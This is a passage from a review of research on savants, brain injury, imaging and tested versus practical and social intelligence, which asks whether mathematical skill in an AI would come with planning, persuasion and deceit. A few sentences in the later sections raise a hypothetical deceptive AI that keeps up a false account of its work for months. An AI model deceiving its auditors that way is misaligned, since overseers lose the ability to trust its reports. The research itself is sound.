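The skill may also be limited to questions about dates. Howe and Smith asked a boy who calculated dates to subtract 1963 from 1981, and he guessed 9,000 and then 3. When they asked how old someone born in 1963 would be in 1981, he usually got it right. He could even answer when the years were 1841 and 2302. This suggests that he did not understand subtraction as a general rule.

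Naming the weekday for a date may not require arithmetic. Norris trained a simple neural network, a program that learns associations from examples, to do this task. It first learned the weekdays for the dates in one month, then how other months related to that month, and then how years related to one another. It could then name the weekday for dates that were not in its training, although it had not been given rules or taught to add. It succeeded only when Norris trained it in these stages, so its success depended partly on his knowledge of the calendar.

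### Savant skill and intelligence tests

Some psychologists regard savants as proof that general intelligence does not exist. Michael Howe argued that human skills are independent of one another and that savants are only an extreme example. But in Hermelin and O'Connor's 1986 study, the savants with higher IQs could calculate over a wider range of years. This suggests that whatever IQ measures still affects how far the skill can develop, but the study included only eight people, so the correlation is very uncertain. Among savant artists, by contrast, those with lower nonverbal IQs produced better drawings.

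Mike Anderson, who worked on the experiments with M.A., proposed a theory that accounts for savants without rejecting g. In his theory, all thinking depends on a basic mechanism whose speed varies between people, which is why scores on different tests correlate. Separate processors devise the procedures for solving particular kinds of problem. Brain damage might slow the basic mechanism but leave one processor intact, and this processor could devise a procedure efficient enough to work at low speed. The theory is hard to test unless psychologists can measure the power of a processor separately from the skill it is supposed to explain.

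A more basic objection is that ordinary IQ tests may underestimate autistic people. The widely used Wechsler tests include many spoken questions, some of which depend on social knowledge. In *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence*, Dawson, Soulières and colleagues (2007) gave 38 autistic children both a Wechsler test and the Progressive Matrices, which require little language. The children scored 30 percentile points higher on the matrices on average. A difference of that size would take a child from the 25th percentile to the 55th, or from an IQ of about 90 to about 102. Children without autism showed no such gap.

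In reply, Bölte, Dziobek and Poustka (2009) studied 48 autistic people and found a much smaller gap, which appeared only in those with a Wechsler IQ below 85. They recommended the Wechsler tests for autistic people with higher scores. Their finding does little to support the usual account of savants, because many savants have IQs well below 85, where the gap remained.

A high score on a visual test can also have a narrow cause. Autistic people often do well at copying a design with coloured blocks, another part of the Wechsler tests. When Shah and Frith showed them designs already divided into block-sized pieces, their advantage disappeared. They had been unusually good at mentally dividing the design into parts, which is a different skill from reasoning. Psychologists have not shown that the high matrices scores have the same explanation, but one visual test isn't enough to determine how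 intelligent someone is.

If M.A.'s low IQ score is accurate, he performed a mathematical procedure well despite low general intelligence. If his matrices score is the better guide, he was an able reasoner with a severe language disability, and his talent for primes is much less surprising. Welling favours the second interpretation, pointing out that several savants who were good at arithmetic had isolated high scores on nonverbal tests of abstract thinking, but he knew of none among savants who were bad at it.

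### The gap between calculation and proof

None of the numerical savants whom Heavey, Welling, Pring and Yamaguchi describe found an original proof, and no documented case has turned up of anyone with low measured intelligence who did. Some research mathematicians are autistic, but they are highly intelligent. The distinguished mathematicians John Conway and Alexander Aitken could both calculate dates in their heads, which shows only that this skill can accompany mathematical talent in people with no general impairment.

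M.A.'s procedure illustrates the difference between calculating and proving. He had to carry out nine divisions, and know when to stop, to decide that 983 is prime. He would have had to show that every composite number has a factor, other than 1, no larger than its square root to prove that the procedure always works. More divisions can't establish this, because it is a claim about infinitely many numbers. M.A. could have followed the rule without wondering why it works, just as Colburn factorised numbers for years without being able to state his method.

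The absence of proofs by savants is weak evidence that they couldn't produce any. The published experiments asked M.A. only to factorise numbers, recognise primes and generate them. Even if he had seen why the square-root rule holds, he could not have said so. Proof also depends on teaching and a shared notation, and few savants have had either. Yamaguchi remarks that finding a savant who had arrived at the idea of a prime number without books or education would be an important discovery, but nobody has confirmed that this happened.

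Savants can do more than repeat what they have learned. One study compared five musical savants, with verbal IQs between 50 and 69, with six children who had had at least two years of music lessons. The savants were better at continuing tunes, inventing new ones and improvising, and judges found their inventions more complex and better balanced. In a separate experiment, a savant pianist with a verbal IQ of 62 made a tenth as many errors as a professional when he reproduced a conventional piece by Grieg from memory, but four times as many as the professional with a less conventional piece by Bartók. He evidently relied on the rules of ordinary harmony, which only the Grieg piece followed.

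Improvisation is the closest that savants come to original work within a system of rules. But an improviser can end a tune in many acceptable ways and change direction if one idea fails, while someone proving a given theorem has to reach exactly that statement without a single invalid step. Savants therefore provide good evidence that people with severe impairments in language and everyday life can calculate well, but almost no evidence that such people could prove difficult theorems.

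## Brain injury and brain imaging

Savants have uneven abilities from early childhood, but an adult can also lose an ability through a stroke, a tumour or a blow to the head. Whatever that adult can still do must be possible without the lost ability, so neuropsychologists have long used such cases to work out which abilities depend on the same parts of the brain.

### Single and double dissociations

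If a patient can still do arithmetic after a stroke but can no longer plan a day's errands, the two abilities may still use the same machinery, because planning might just be harder. Suppose both draw on a single capacity, and arithmetic needs 50 per cent of the normal amount while planning needs 80. A stroke that leaves the patient with 60 per cent would then spare arithmetic but make planning impossible.

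A second patient who can plan but can't do arithmetic rules out this explanation, because any amount of the shared capacity that is enough for planning would also be enough for arithmetic. Each ability must depend on something that the other doesn't need, though they may still have a lot in common. Similarly, a car's horn and headlights run off the same battery, but either can fail while the other still works.

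Double dissociations can also occur by chance. If two tests correlate at 0.7, about one healthy person in 20 will score at least 1.5 standard deviations higher on one than on the other. A researcher who searches the records of several hundred patients will therefore find some with each profile, even if their injuries didn't cause the difference. The convincing cases are patients who fail at something almost every healthy adult can do.

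### Calculation without grammar

*Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) describes three men in their late fifties who had severe aphasia, a loss of language, after large injuries to the left side of the brain. One, S.O., had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills.

The men could match about nine in ten spoken words to the right picture, but they could not use grammar to understand a sentence. When they heard "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that event and one with the roles reversed, they did no better than chance. But they had little trouble with order and structure in arithmetic, where 59 − 13 is different from 13 − 59.

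| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the picture for a spoken sentence (guessing gives about 50) | 49 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Subtractions in both orders, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Divisions in both orders, such as 60 ÷ 12 and 12 ÷ 60 | 37 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Calculations with brackets | 45 of 64 | 52 of 64 | 43 of 64 |

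The calculations with brackets resembled grammar more closely. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but anyone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right will get 24. Together the men made 52 mistakes on these problems, and only seven came from ignoring the brackets. In another task they had to write a number between two whole numbers, then keep writing larger ones that were still below the upper limit. S.O. began with 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, and later went on to 2.9999. He seems to have understood that he could apply the same rule indefinitely.

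S.O. wasn't translating the problems into words either. He could write the correct digits for any quantity of counters up to 20, but he wrote the correct number word only 14 per cent of the time.

Varley and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. The adult brain may have separate mechanisms for the structure of sentences and the structure of calculations. Or it may have one mechanism for both, which the injuries cut off from language but not from digits. The results fit both explanations, and the second would mean that language and mathematics share a good deal of their processing.

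These injuries separated calculation from persuasion in a sense, since a man who can't put a sentence together can hardly persuade anyone. But they probably left intact the understanding of other people that persuasion also needs. Varley and Siegal had previously tested a patient with a similar loss of grammar, who knew that someone who had not looked inside a familiar container would be wrong about its unexpected contents.

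### Loss of arithmetic

Most people with aphasia fare worse than these three. According to *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, roughly 30 per cent of stroke survivors have acalculia, an acquired difficulty with numbers, and more severe aphasia tends to accompany more severe acalculia. Individuals varied widely in *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*. Some participants did well on most number tasks, while two with Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, were severely impaired. These associations are weak evidence that language and arithmetic share brain mechanisms, because one blocked artery can damage neighbouring regions with different functions.

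Some patients have the opposite loss. In *The Mathematical Brain*, Butterworth describes an Italian woman, Signora Gaddi, who had kept the accounts of her family's hotel. After a stroke she could still talk and reason, but she could not count past four. In *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia*, Rath, Domahs and colleagues (2015) also report double dissociations, in which some patients do worse with language and others with number. Dementia can also affect arithmetic disproportionately. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes 14 people with a form of dementia that mainly affects language. They did worse than 28 healthy people on number tasks, especially calculation, and their language problems did not fully explain the difference.

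Arithmetic itself has several parts. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* reviews a brain-imaging study of 28 adults in which the angular gyrus was most active when people remembered an answer, whereas a wider network was active when they worked it out. But S.A. and P.R., who had extensive damage to the angular gyrus, still multiplied well, even though multiplication relies on memorised tables. S.O., whose angular gyrus was intact, had the most difficulty. Injuries are better evidence than imaging of which regions a task requires, because a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it.

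### Brain scans of mathematicians

Few patients with brain injuries were advanced mathematicians, so most evidence about the brain during advanced mathematics comes from functional MRI, which detects the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve-cell activity. *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) reports scans of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 equally educated people from the humanities who had taken no mathematics since high school.

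Participants listened to 90 short statements and had four seconds after each to decide whether it was true, false or meaningless. Seventy-two came from algebra, analysis, geometry and topology, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant". The other 18 were about history and nature. The mathematicians judged 63 per cent of the mathematical statements and 65 per cent of the others correctly. The humanities group did about as well on history and nature, at 64 per cent, but scored only 37 per cent in mathematics, where guessing would give 33.

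When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose on both sides of the brain, mainly in the intraparietal sulcus (a groove towards the top and back), the inferior temporal cortex (low down at the side) and parts of the prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead). All four branches of mathematics activated these areas, even algebra, whose nested formulas resemble nested sentences. Statements about history and nature activated different areas, including the angular gyrus and the front of the temporal lobe.

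Amalric and Dehaene also examined seven areas on the left side of the brain that process sentences. All were active while participants listened, but mathematical statements never activated them more than statements about general knowledge did. In *Cortical circuits for mathematical knowledge* (2018), a later review of three imaging studies, Amalric and Dehaene reject the idea that the brain stores mathematics together with knowledge of history, geography and famous people.

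The brain areas that advanced mathematics activated were also active when mathematicians did arithmetic such as 7 − 2 or just looked at numerals. The overlap remained after the researchers excluded every statement that referred to numbers, even indirectly. This suggests that advanced mathematics develops out of basic ideas of number and space, although brain scans of adults can't show which came first. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari said that becoming an expert might instead change how a person does arithmetic. He suggested teaching advanced mathematics to beginners and scanning them as they learn.

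### The multiple-demand network

The brain areas that mathematicians use for mathematics coincide with the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active in many kinds of difficult task. *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) lists perception, memory and holding back a response among the examples. Tests of fluid intelligence activate the network strongly. John Duncan, a co-author of the paper and the neuroscientist who named the network, thinks it maintains a temporary model of the facts, rules and goals of the current task.

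Proving a theorem and planning a journey both need such a model, and this shared need is the best support brain imaging gives the bundling claim. The network is also a plausible location for the general processes in Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory.

Amalric and Dehaene accept the overlap but doubt that the network is fully general. General-knowledge statements did not activate it, although participants got about as many of them wrong as mathematical statements. Even the easiest mathematical statements produced more activity than the hardest statements about history and nature, so difficulty alone can't explain the result.

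However, judging those statements was a poor proxy for planning. Someone judging whether the ancient Greeks enslaved debtors mainly searches her memory, even if she has never considered the question. The question may be hard because the fact is obscure rather than because answering it takes many steps. Amalric and Dehaene conclude that the network is involved in flexible, abstract and novel reasoning, which would presumably include much of planning. Their results separate mathematics from language and stored knowledge far better than they separate it from planning.

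Overlap on a scan doesn't prove that two tasks rely on the same brain mechanisms either. The scanner divided the brain into cubes 1.5 millimetres across, each containing many thousands of nerve cells, and two tasks could use different cells in the same cube.

Studies of brain injuries differ on which regions fluid intelligence requires. HealthDay reports that damage to a network of frontal and parietal regions, mainly on the left, was associated with lower general intelligence and poorer executive function, the control of one's own attention and behaviour. But *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) found a loss of fluid intelligence mostly in patients with damage to the right frontal lobe, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*. If this finding is right, solving unfamiliar problems may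 depend critically on a much smaller part of the brain than the scans suggest.

### High test scores and poor decisions

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR. He had been a successful accountant, a happily married father of two and, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, a leader in his community. An operation to remove a large tumour then damaged the underside and inner surface of both his frontal lobes.

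His intelligence and memory were still above average afterwards, and he did very well on many neuropsychological tests. But *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that he divorced twice in two years, drifted through several jobs and went bankrupt in a venture with a partner of doubtful reputation. He could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant.

EVR's case shows a striking dissociation between test scores and practical judgement, but the dissociation would be weaker if his tests had missed a loss of reasoning ability. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* notes that some researchers attribute normal IQs after frontal damage to older tests that measured fluid intelligence poorly and relied heavily on knowledge, which usually survives such damage. This explanation is controversial, since a later study by Tranel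 and colleagues found no link between frontal damage and poorer scores on a matrix reasoning test.

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, devised two tests that resemble ordinary life more closely. In one, patients went to a London shopping street with a list of errands. They had to buy things such as a brown loaf, find the information they needed to send a postcard, and spend as little as possible. In the other, they had to divide their time between six simple tasks at a desk.

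Three patients with frontal injuries had severe difficulty with both tests, typically because they spent too long on one task. Yet all three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and two also did well on other tests of frontal-lobe function. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not recall it later without a prompt in front of them.

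An intelligence test hardly requires this ability, because the examiner decides what comes next, and a school mathematics paper requires little of it. But a mathematician who spends months on a proof has to remember to return to unfinished steps. Nobody asked these patients to do anything similar, so their test scores show only that they could still solve short problems set by someone else.

The effects of frontal damage also differ from person to person. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with an injury very like Gage's, the American whose personality reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his head in 1848. E.L. had largely normal intellectual and social abilities over eight years of testing, but standard tests did not detect his problems with decisions.

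### Which problems lost fluid intelligence explains

Roca and colleagues asked whether the problems of people with frontal injuries are specific or just the result of lower fluid intelligence. They compared 44 patients with 33 healthy people of similar age and estimated IQ before injury. The patients averaged 91 on a fluid intelligence test that used geometrical puzzles, and the healthy group averaged 104.

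The patients also made 4.9 more errors on average at card sorting, in which they had to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and work it out again each time the rule changed. Across both groups, each extra point of fluid intelligence was associated with about 0.33 fewer errors, so the 13-point gap between the groups would account for about 4.3 of the patients' extra errors.

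The researchers then gave 21 of the patients and 25 healthy people a wider range of tests. In the Hotel Task, participants had 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as sorting coins and looking up telephone numbers, and the ideal was to spend three minutes on each. In the Faux Pas test, they read 20 stories and had to spot the ten in which someone unintentionally said something hurtful. In the gambling test, they had to learn that some packs of cards lose money in the long run.

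| Test | Patients | Healthy people | p for the difference, after adjusting for fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | 0.36 |
| Naming words that begin with F, A or S | 34.1 | 42.1 | 0.07 |
| Gambling (safe choices minus risky ones) | −1.2 | 13.8 | 0.29 |
| Hotel Task (seconds away from the ideal division of time) | 585 | 319 | below 0.01 |
| Explaining proverbs (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | below 0.01 |
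| Faux Pas (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | below 0.01 |

Lost fluid intelligence could account for the patients' difficulty with card sorting and gambling, but not with planning their time or noticing a social blunder. Scores on the Hotel Task, which tests time planning, correlated at 0.25 with fluid intelligence. If the gap in fluid intelligence was again about 13 points, it would explain roughly 50 seconds of the 266-second difference between the groups. The problems that fluid intelligence did not explain were worse in patients with more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe.

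This makes it more likely that planning and social judgement need something beyond fluid intelligence, though random error in the fluid intelligence scores may exaggerate the remaining difference. The social deficit was also small, at less than two stories out of 20, and the patients were no worse than healthy people at judging feelings from photographs of eyes.

Other researchers found that even word naming involves more than fluid intelligence. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, patients with frontal damage named far fewer words than healthy people, and adjusting for fluid intelligence did not remove the difference. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* also concludes that fluid intelligence doesn't fully explain fluency.

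Studies like these probably make abilities look more separate than they are, because people who have lost most of their abilities can't take part. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* had to exclude 78 patients, 60 of them because they could not cope with the tests and so had few or no results. Most of those 60 had very large frontal injuries.

### Injury before and after learning

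EVR learned accountancy before his injury, so his case doesn't show that he could have learned it without practical and social judgement. The same applies to the three men with aphasia, as The Psychologist points out, since they had normal language when they learned arithmetic. Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children learn mathematics. They also cite children whose language never developed normally but who are good with numbers, which suggests that this help isn't always essential.

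Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, followed children from preschool into the first years of elementary school and scanned them as they listened to mathematical sentences. The brain's network for mathematics was already in place before they started school, with some specialisation for arithmetic and geometry. Schooling refined the network but didn't create it. Preschool children can already talk, though, and have spent years with other people, so the finding doesn't show that the network could develop without language or social experience.

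People injured in infancy provide a better test. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults with prefrontal damage from early childhood. One had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. He reached the usual developmental milestones, but by age nine he lacked motivation and had little contact with other children. Both patients grew up with normal basic cognitive abilities but severely impaired social behaviour.

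The two patients evidently didn't need good social judgement to acquire ordinary reasoning skills. But normal cognitive abilities fall far short of the ability to prove difficult theorems, and neither patient completely lacked social understanding. Both had learned to talk and had grown up in families.

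## How practical, social and strategic skill relate to tested intelligence

Psychologists have tested both reasoning and social judgement in many thousands of healthy people, which reveals more about the link between them than two cases of childhood brain injury can. Several of their tests come close to measuring the abilities that safety researchers fear in an AI that proves theorems, though none measures them exactly. Researchers test planning with puzzles, strategy games and simulated factories, and the ability to read people with tests of recognising emotions. They use records of who becomes a leader to study influence, and tests of judgement about awkward situations to study how people cope with working life. No standard test measures how well someone can talk a sceptical expert out of an objection, or whether people know that they are being tested.

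### Tacit knowledge

The American psychologist Robert Sternberg divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical abilities. He and Richard Wagner measured practical ability by testing tacit knowledge, which is what people need to know to succeed but seldom learn from a teacher or a book. *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence* (Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg, 2002) gives the example of an army officer with an interfering commander. The officer had seen a colleague lose his post after constantly taking routine matters to the commander, so he solved most problems himself and asked for help only twice.

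A tacit-knowledge test describes a situation, such as a quarrel between two subordinates, and asks people to rate several ways of dealing with it. Researchers usually score the ratings by comparing them with experts' ratings. A high score therefore means agreeing with people who have already succeeded in the job, whether or not their opinions explain their success.

Hedlund and colleagues argue that practical problems differ in kind from academic ones. An academic problem comes already formulated by someone else, includes all the necessary information and has one right answer. A practical problem is vague, lacks information and has several acceptable answers, each with drawbacks. By this description, proving a given theorem is a highly academic problem, but deciding which theorem deserves years of work is a practical one.

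In most of the studies that Hedlund and colleagues review, tacit knowledge was hardly related to g. Students, managers and salespeople who did well at verbal reasoning did not score significantly higher on tacit knowledge. Eddy (1988) gave a tacit knowledge test for managers to 631 Air Force recruits and found correlations near zero with all four parts of the armed forces' aptitude battery, including mathematics. Among military leaders, correlations between tacit knowledge and verbal reasoning ranged from near zero to 0.25. In rural Kenya, children who knew more about herbal medicines did worse on tests of g. Hedlund and colleagues suggest that some communities develop practical skills at the expense of academic ones.

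Tacit knowledge also predicted performance after researchers controlled for intelligence. It explained a further 32 per cent of the variance in business executives' scores on a management simulation, but only 4 to 6 per cent of the variance in military leaders' effectiveness. The military figure is probably the better guide, because the business study included only 45 executives.

Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, attacked the broader claim that there is a general factor of practical intelligence that is separate from g and predicts success at least as well. She accused Sternberg's group of reporting results selectively and ignoring contrary evidence. She also argued that a few poorly documented studies in five occupations could not displace g, whatever they found. Sternberg replied in the same journal that the studies belonged to a wider programme of research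 on his theory. In *Academic and practical intelligence*, also from Sternberg's group, Grigorenko accepts that there is solid evidence that ordinary intelligence tests predict performance to some degree in many situations. The two sides therefore disagree more about how general practical intelligence is than about whether g matters.

The choice of people tested makes the near-zero correlations less convincing. According to *Is practical intelligence a real ability separate from general intelligence*, a page from RIOT IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests, the early studies used students from an elite university who averaged about 45 or 46 out of 50 on the verbal test, leaving hardly any room for differences between them. If verbal reasoning and tacit knowledge correlated at 0.5 in the population, the correlation would drop to 0.28 in a group whose verbal scores varied half as much.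 Eddy's recruits covered a wider range of ability, but probably few of them had management experience, and a test of what managers learn on the job will not measure much in people who have never managed.

Psychologists can correct correlations for a restricted range of scores only by making assumptions about people they did not test. When Sternberg objected to such corrections, Brody (2003) conceded that the assumptions may be wrong but pointed out that uncorrected correlations are distorted too.

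The evidence that practical intelligence is general is also thin. Wagner found that undergraduates who did well on a test for managers tended to do well on one for academic psychologists, with a correlation of 0.58. But the two tests had the same format and the undergraduates had done neither job, so they may have relied on common sense about what examiners want. *Practical intelligence and tacit knowledge* (2006) acknowledges that tests of job knowledge may hide how general the ability is and how it relates to g, and uses three tests about everyday life instead. Tacit-knowledge tests seem to measure something that intelligence tests miss, and the simplest explanation is that people learn different things from different jobs.

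### Situational judgement tests

Employers use a very similar method to choose staff. Situational judgement tests describe a problem at work and offer several responses, and researchers have given them to far more people than Sternberg's group tested. *Situational Judgment Tests, Response Instructions, and Validity* (McDaniel, Hartman and colleagues, 2007) combined results from 30,859 people. Scores correlated more strongly with g when the tests asked which response was best (0.35, based on 24,656 people) than when they asked what the person would actually do (0.19, based on 6,203 people). Both correlations are corrected for measurement error.

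The difference resembles the one between maximal and typical performance. Intelligence helps people see the best response to a difficult colleague but has less to do with whether they say they would choose it. Job candidates have reason to give the best answer to either question. *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* reports an experiment in which 2,184 medical college applicants took the same test with one of the two instructions, assigned at random. The two groups had almost the same average score, unlike groups of volunteers with nothing at stake. Scores still correlated more strongly with cognitive ability in the group that had to pick the best response.

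It is harder to say which ability these tests measure. *Situational Judgment Tests*, a review of how well they predict performance, criticizes many studies for not reporting it. The tests that could be classified most often measured leadership or skill with people. A correlation of 0.35 with g could therefore mean that intelligent people understand their colleagues better, or just that they read long descriptions of office problems more carefully.

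### Arithmetic in shops and at the racetrack

People who are good at practical calculation are sometimes bad at the same calculation on paper. In *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann bought things from five young street vendors in Brazil, who worked out 98 per cent of the prices correctly. The children got only 37 per cent right when the researchers later gave them the same sums without goods or customers. American shoppers in a study by Lave and colleagues could work out which package was the best value but did worse on a written mathematics test. These results don't show that practical and mathematical ability are independent, since nobody compared the best vendors with the worst.

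Ceci and Liker, in *A Day at the Races*, tried to show this for a much more complicated skill. They asked 30 men who regularly went to an American racetrack to predict which horse would be the favourite when betting closed, which meant anticipating how the crowd would bet. The 14 experts among them combined facts about the horse, the driver and the track so that the importance of each fact depended on the others. The experts had an average IQ of 100.8 and the other 16 men 99.3, and Ceci and Liker found no relation between IQ and the complexity of a man's reasoning.

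Detterman and Spry disputed this in 1988 after reanalysing the data. Their main result, as reported in *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019), was that experts with higher IQs picked the favourite more often (r = 0.35), whereas the correlation among non-experts was −0.25. Correcting for unreliable measurement raised the experts' correlation to 0.59. A correction that large implies that the reliabilities of the IQ and success measures had a product of about 0.35, so the measure of success was largely noise.

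With 14 men, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.22 to 0.74, and only a correlation above 0.53 would have been statistically significant. *What Use Is Intelligence?* (Hunt, 2011) uses the racetrack study as an example of research too small to detect anything but a large relationship. The study is good evidence that a man of ordinary intelligence can learn to reason in a complex way about something he has followed for years, but it is not evidence that intelligence makes no difference.

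### Everyday functioning in autistic people

Autistic people of average or high intelligence often have more trouble with daily life than their test scores suggest. In *Investigating the factors underlying adaptive functioning in autism*, Tillmann, San José Cáceres and colleagues (2019) studied 417 autistic people aged 6 to 31 in several European countries. They measured everyday functioning with the Vineland scales, for which a parent describes how the person communicates, gets on with others and manages tasks such as washing, shopping and handling money. The scales have the same mean and standard deviation as IQ, so the two scores are easy to compare.

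The participants' average IQ was 96.6, close to that of the general population, but their average Vineland score was 70.3, two standard deviations below the population average. For 71 per cent of them, the Vineland score was more than 15 points lower than the IQ. In a population where both scores average 100 and correlate at 0.5, only 16 per cent of people would have a Vineland score that far below their IQ.

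Yet the two scores were correlated, at 0.38 to 0.53 depending on the scale. More intelligent autistic people usually function better than less intelligent ones, though worse than non-autistic people of the same intelligence. *The Misnomer of "High Functioning Autism"* (Alvares, Bebbington et al., 2019) found a weaker relationship among 1,183 Australian autistic children without an intellectual disability. Their IQ was not significantly correlated with their social functioning, although even a correlation of 0.1 would normally be significant in a group that large. Leaving out children with an intellectual disability narrows the range of IQ and so weakens the correlation, but it can't explain a value so near zero unless the relationship was weak to begin with.

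The consequences can last into adulthood. *Emotion Perception Mediates the Predictive Relationship Between Verbal Ability and Functional Outcome* describes 41 autistic adults, 37 of whom had IQs of 90 or more. More than half lived with their parents. Of the 28 who were not students, ten had full-time jobs and ten had no work. *Executive functions in daily living skills* reports that autistic adults with higher IQs were no better at managing daily life.

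This is the largest body of evidence for intelligence without practical skill, but it has two limits. First, social difficulty is part of the definition of autism, so low social scores partly reflect how doctors choose whom to diagnose. That objection doesn't apply to shopping or washing, where the average was also low, at 72.4. Second, the Vineland scales measure what people do rather than what they could do, so a man who never cooks because his mother always has will lose marks even if he could follow a recipe.

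### Recognising emotions and thoughts

More intelligent people are only slightly better at recognising emotions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Emotion Recognition Ability and Intelligence* (Schlegel, Palese and colleagues, 2020) combined 471 results from 133 samples and found an average correlation of 0.19. The correlation was similar for reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and memory. It was higher for tests that combined face, voice and posture than for those using still photographs, and higher for more reliable tests. This suggests that 0.19 underestimates the correlation in real life, where people move and speak.

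Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, is closer to what a deceptive system would need. In the most popular test of it for adults, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, people see 36 photographs of the area around someone's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what that person is thinking or feeling. Baker, Peterson and colleagues (2014), in *Eyes and IQ*, combined results from 3,583 people and found that scores on the test correlated with intelligence at 0.24.

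There is serious doubt about whether the test measures theory of mind. People taking it do not have to work out what anyone believes or intends, and they need to know words such as "despondent", so part of the correlation with intelligence may come from vocabulary. Oakley, Brewer and colleagues (2016), in *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion*, gave the test to autistic people and to others who were equally good at identifying their own feelings. The autistic people did just as well on it but were worse at explaining the behaviour of characters in a film. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Construct Validity Evidence Reporting Practices for the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, reviewed 1,461 studies that had used the test and found that 63 per cent gave no evidence of its validity. The evidence in the rest often fell short of accepted standards. The figure of 0.24 is therefore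 better evidence about naming expressions than about outwitting people.

### Leadership, persuasion and deceit

Psychologists know more about leadership than about persuasion. In *Intelligence and Leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) combined 151 samples and estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.27 after correcting for restricted range, or 0.21 without that correction. Some of the studies measured how well leaders performed, and others measured only who emerged as the leader of a group.

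A leader may also be too intelligent for the people being led. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer from Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) tested 379 middle managers and asked their colleagues to rate how they led. The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. Simonton had predicted such a peak in 1985, on the theory that followers find it hard to understand someone much more intelligent than they are. But the ratings measured how colleagues saw the managers, and a very intelligent manager might get worse ratings and still make better decisions. Few of the managers had IQs far above 120, so the shape of the curve there is uncertain.

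Sweden has better data on who reaches the top, because for decades almost every young man took an intelligence test for military service. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked the results of more than a million men to their later careers. The typical head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, or an IQ of about 114. Chief executives had about the same cognitive ability as doctors but did considerably better in an interview in which a psychologist judged qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and social skill. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same records and found that Swedish politicians were on average more intelligent than the people they represented, and also more intelligent than their own brothers.

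An IQ of 114 is well above average but far from exceptional. More than a million Swedes are at least that intelligent, and almost none of them runs a large company. Intelligence makes people more likely to reach a position of power, but other factors, including ambition, connections and luck, must explain most of the difference between those who do and those who don't.

Deceit is even closer to what an auditor of an AI system would worry about. In *"You Can't Kid a Kidder"* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2012), 51 adults took turns lying or telling the truth about their opinions while the others in their group guessed which. Those who were good at spotting lies were also good at telling them, but neither skill was significantly related to intelligence or emotional ability. With 51 people, a correlation of 0.2 would usually not reach significance. Each speaker also had only about 20 seconds to give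 an opinion and argue for it. Keeping up a false account of a complicated piece of work for months would need memory and planning, and is probably more closely related to g.

O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) combined 48 samples in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* and found no consistent relation between intelligence and Machiavellianism, a willingness to use other people for one's own ends.

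### Games against other people

Economists have measured strategic reasoning more directly than psychologists have. Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, put 780 students into groups of three. Each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70 per cent of the group's average won a prize. A student who expects the others to average 50 should choose 35, if we ignore the effect of her own choice on the average. If she expects them to choose 35 for the same reason, she should choose 24.5. Each further step of this reasoning takes her closer to 0, the only number that everyone can choose without anyone wanting to change.

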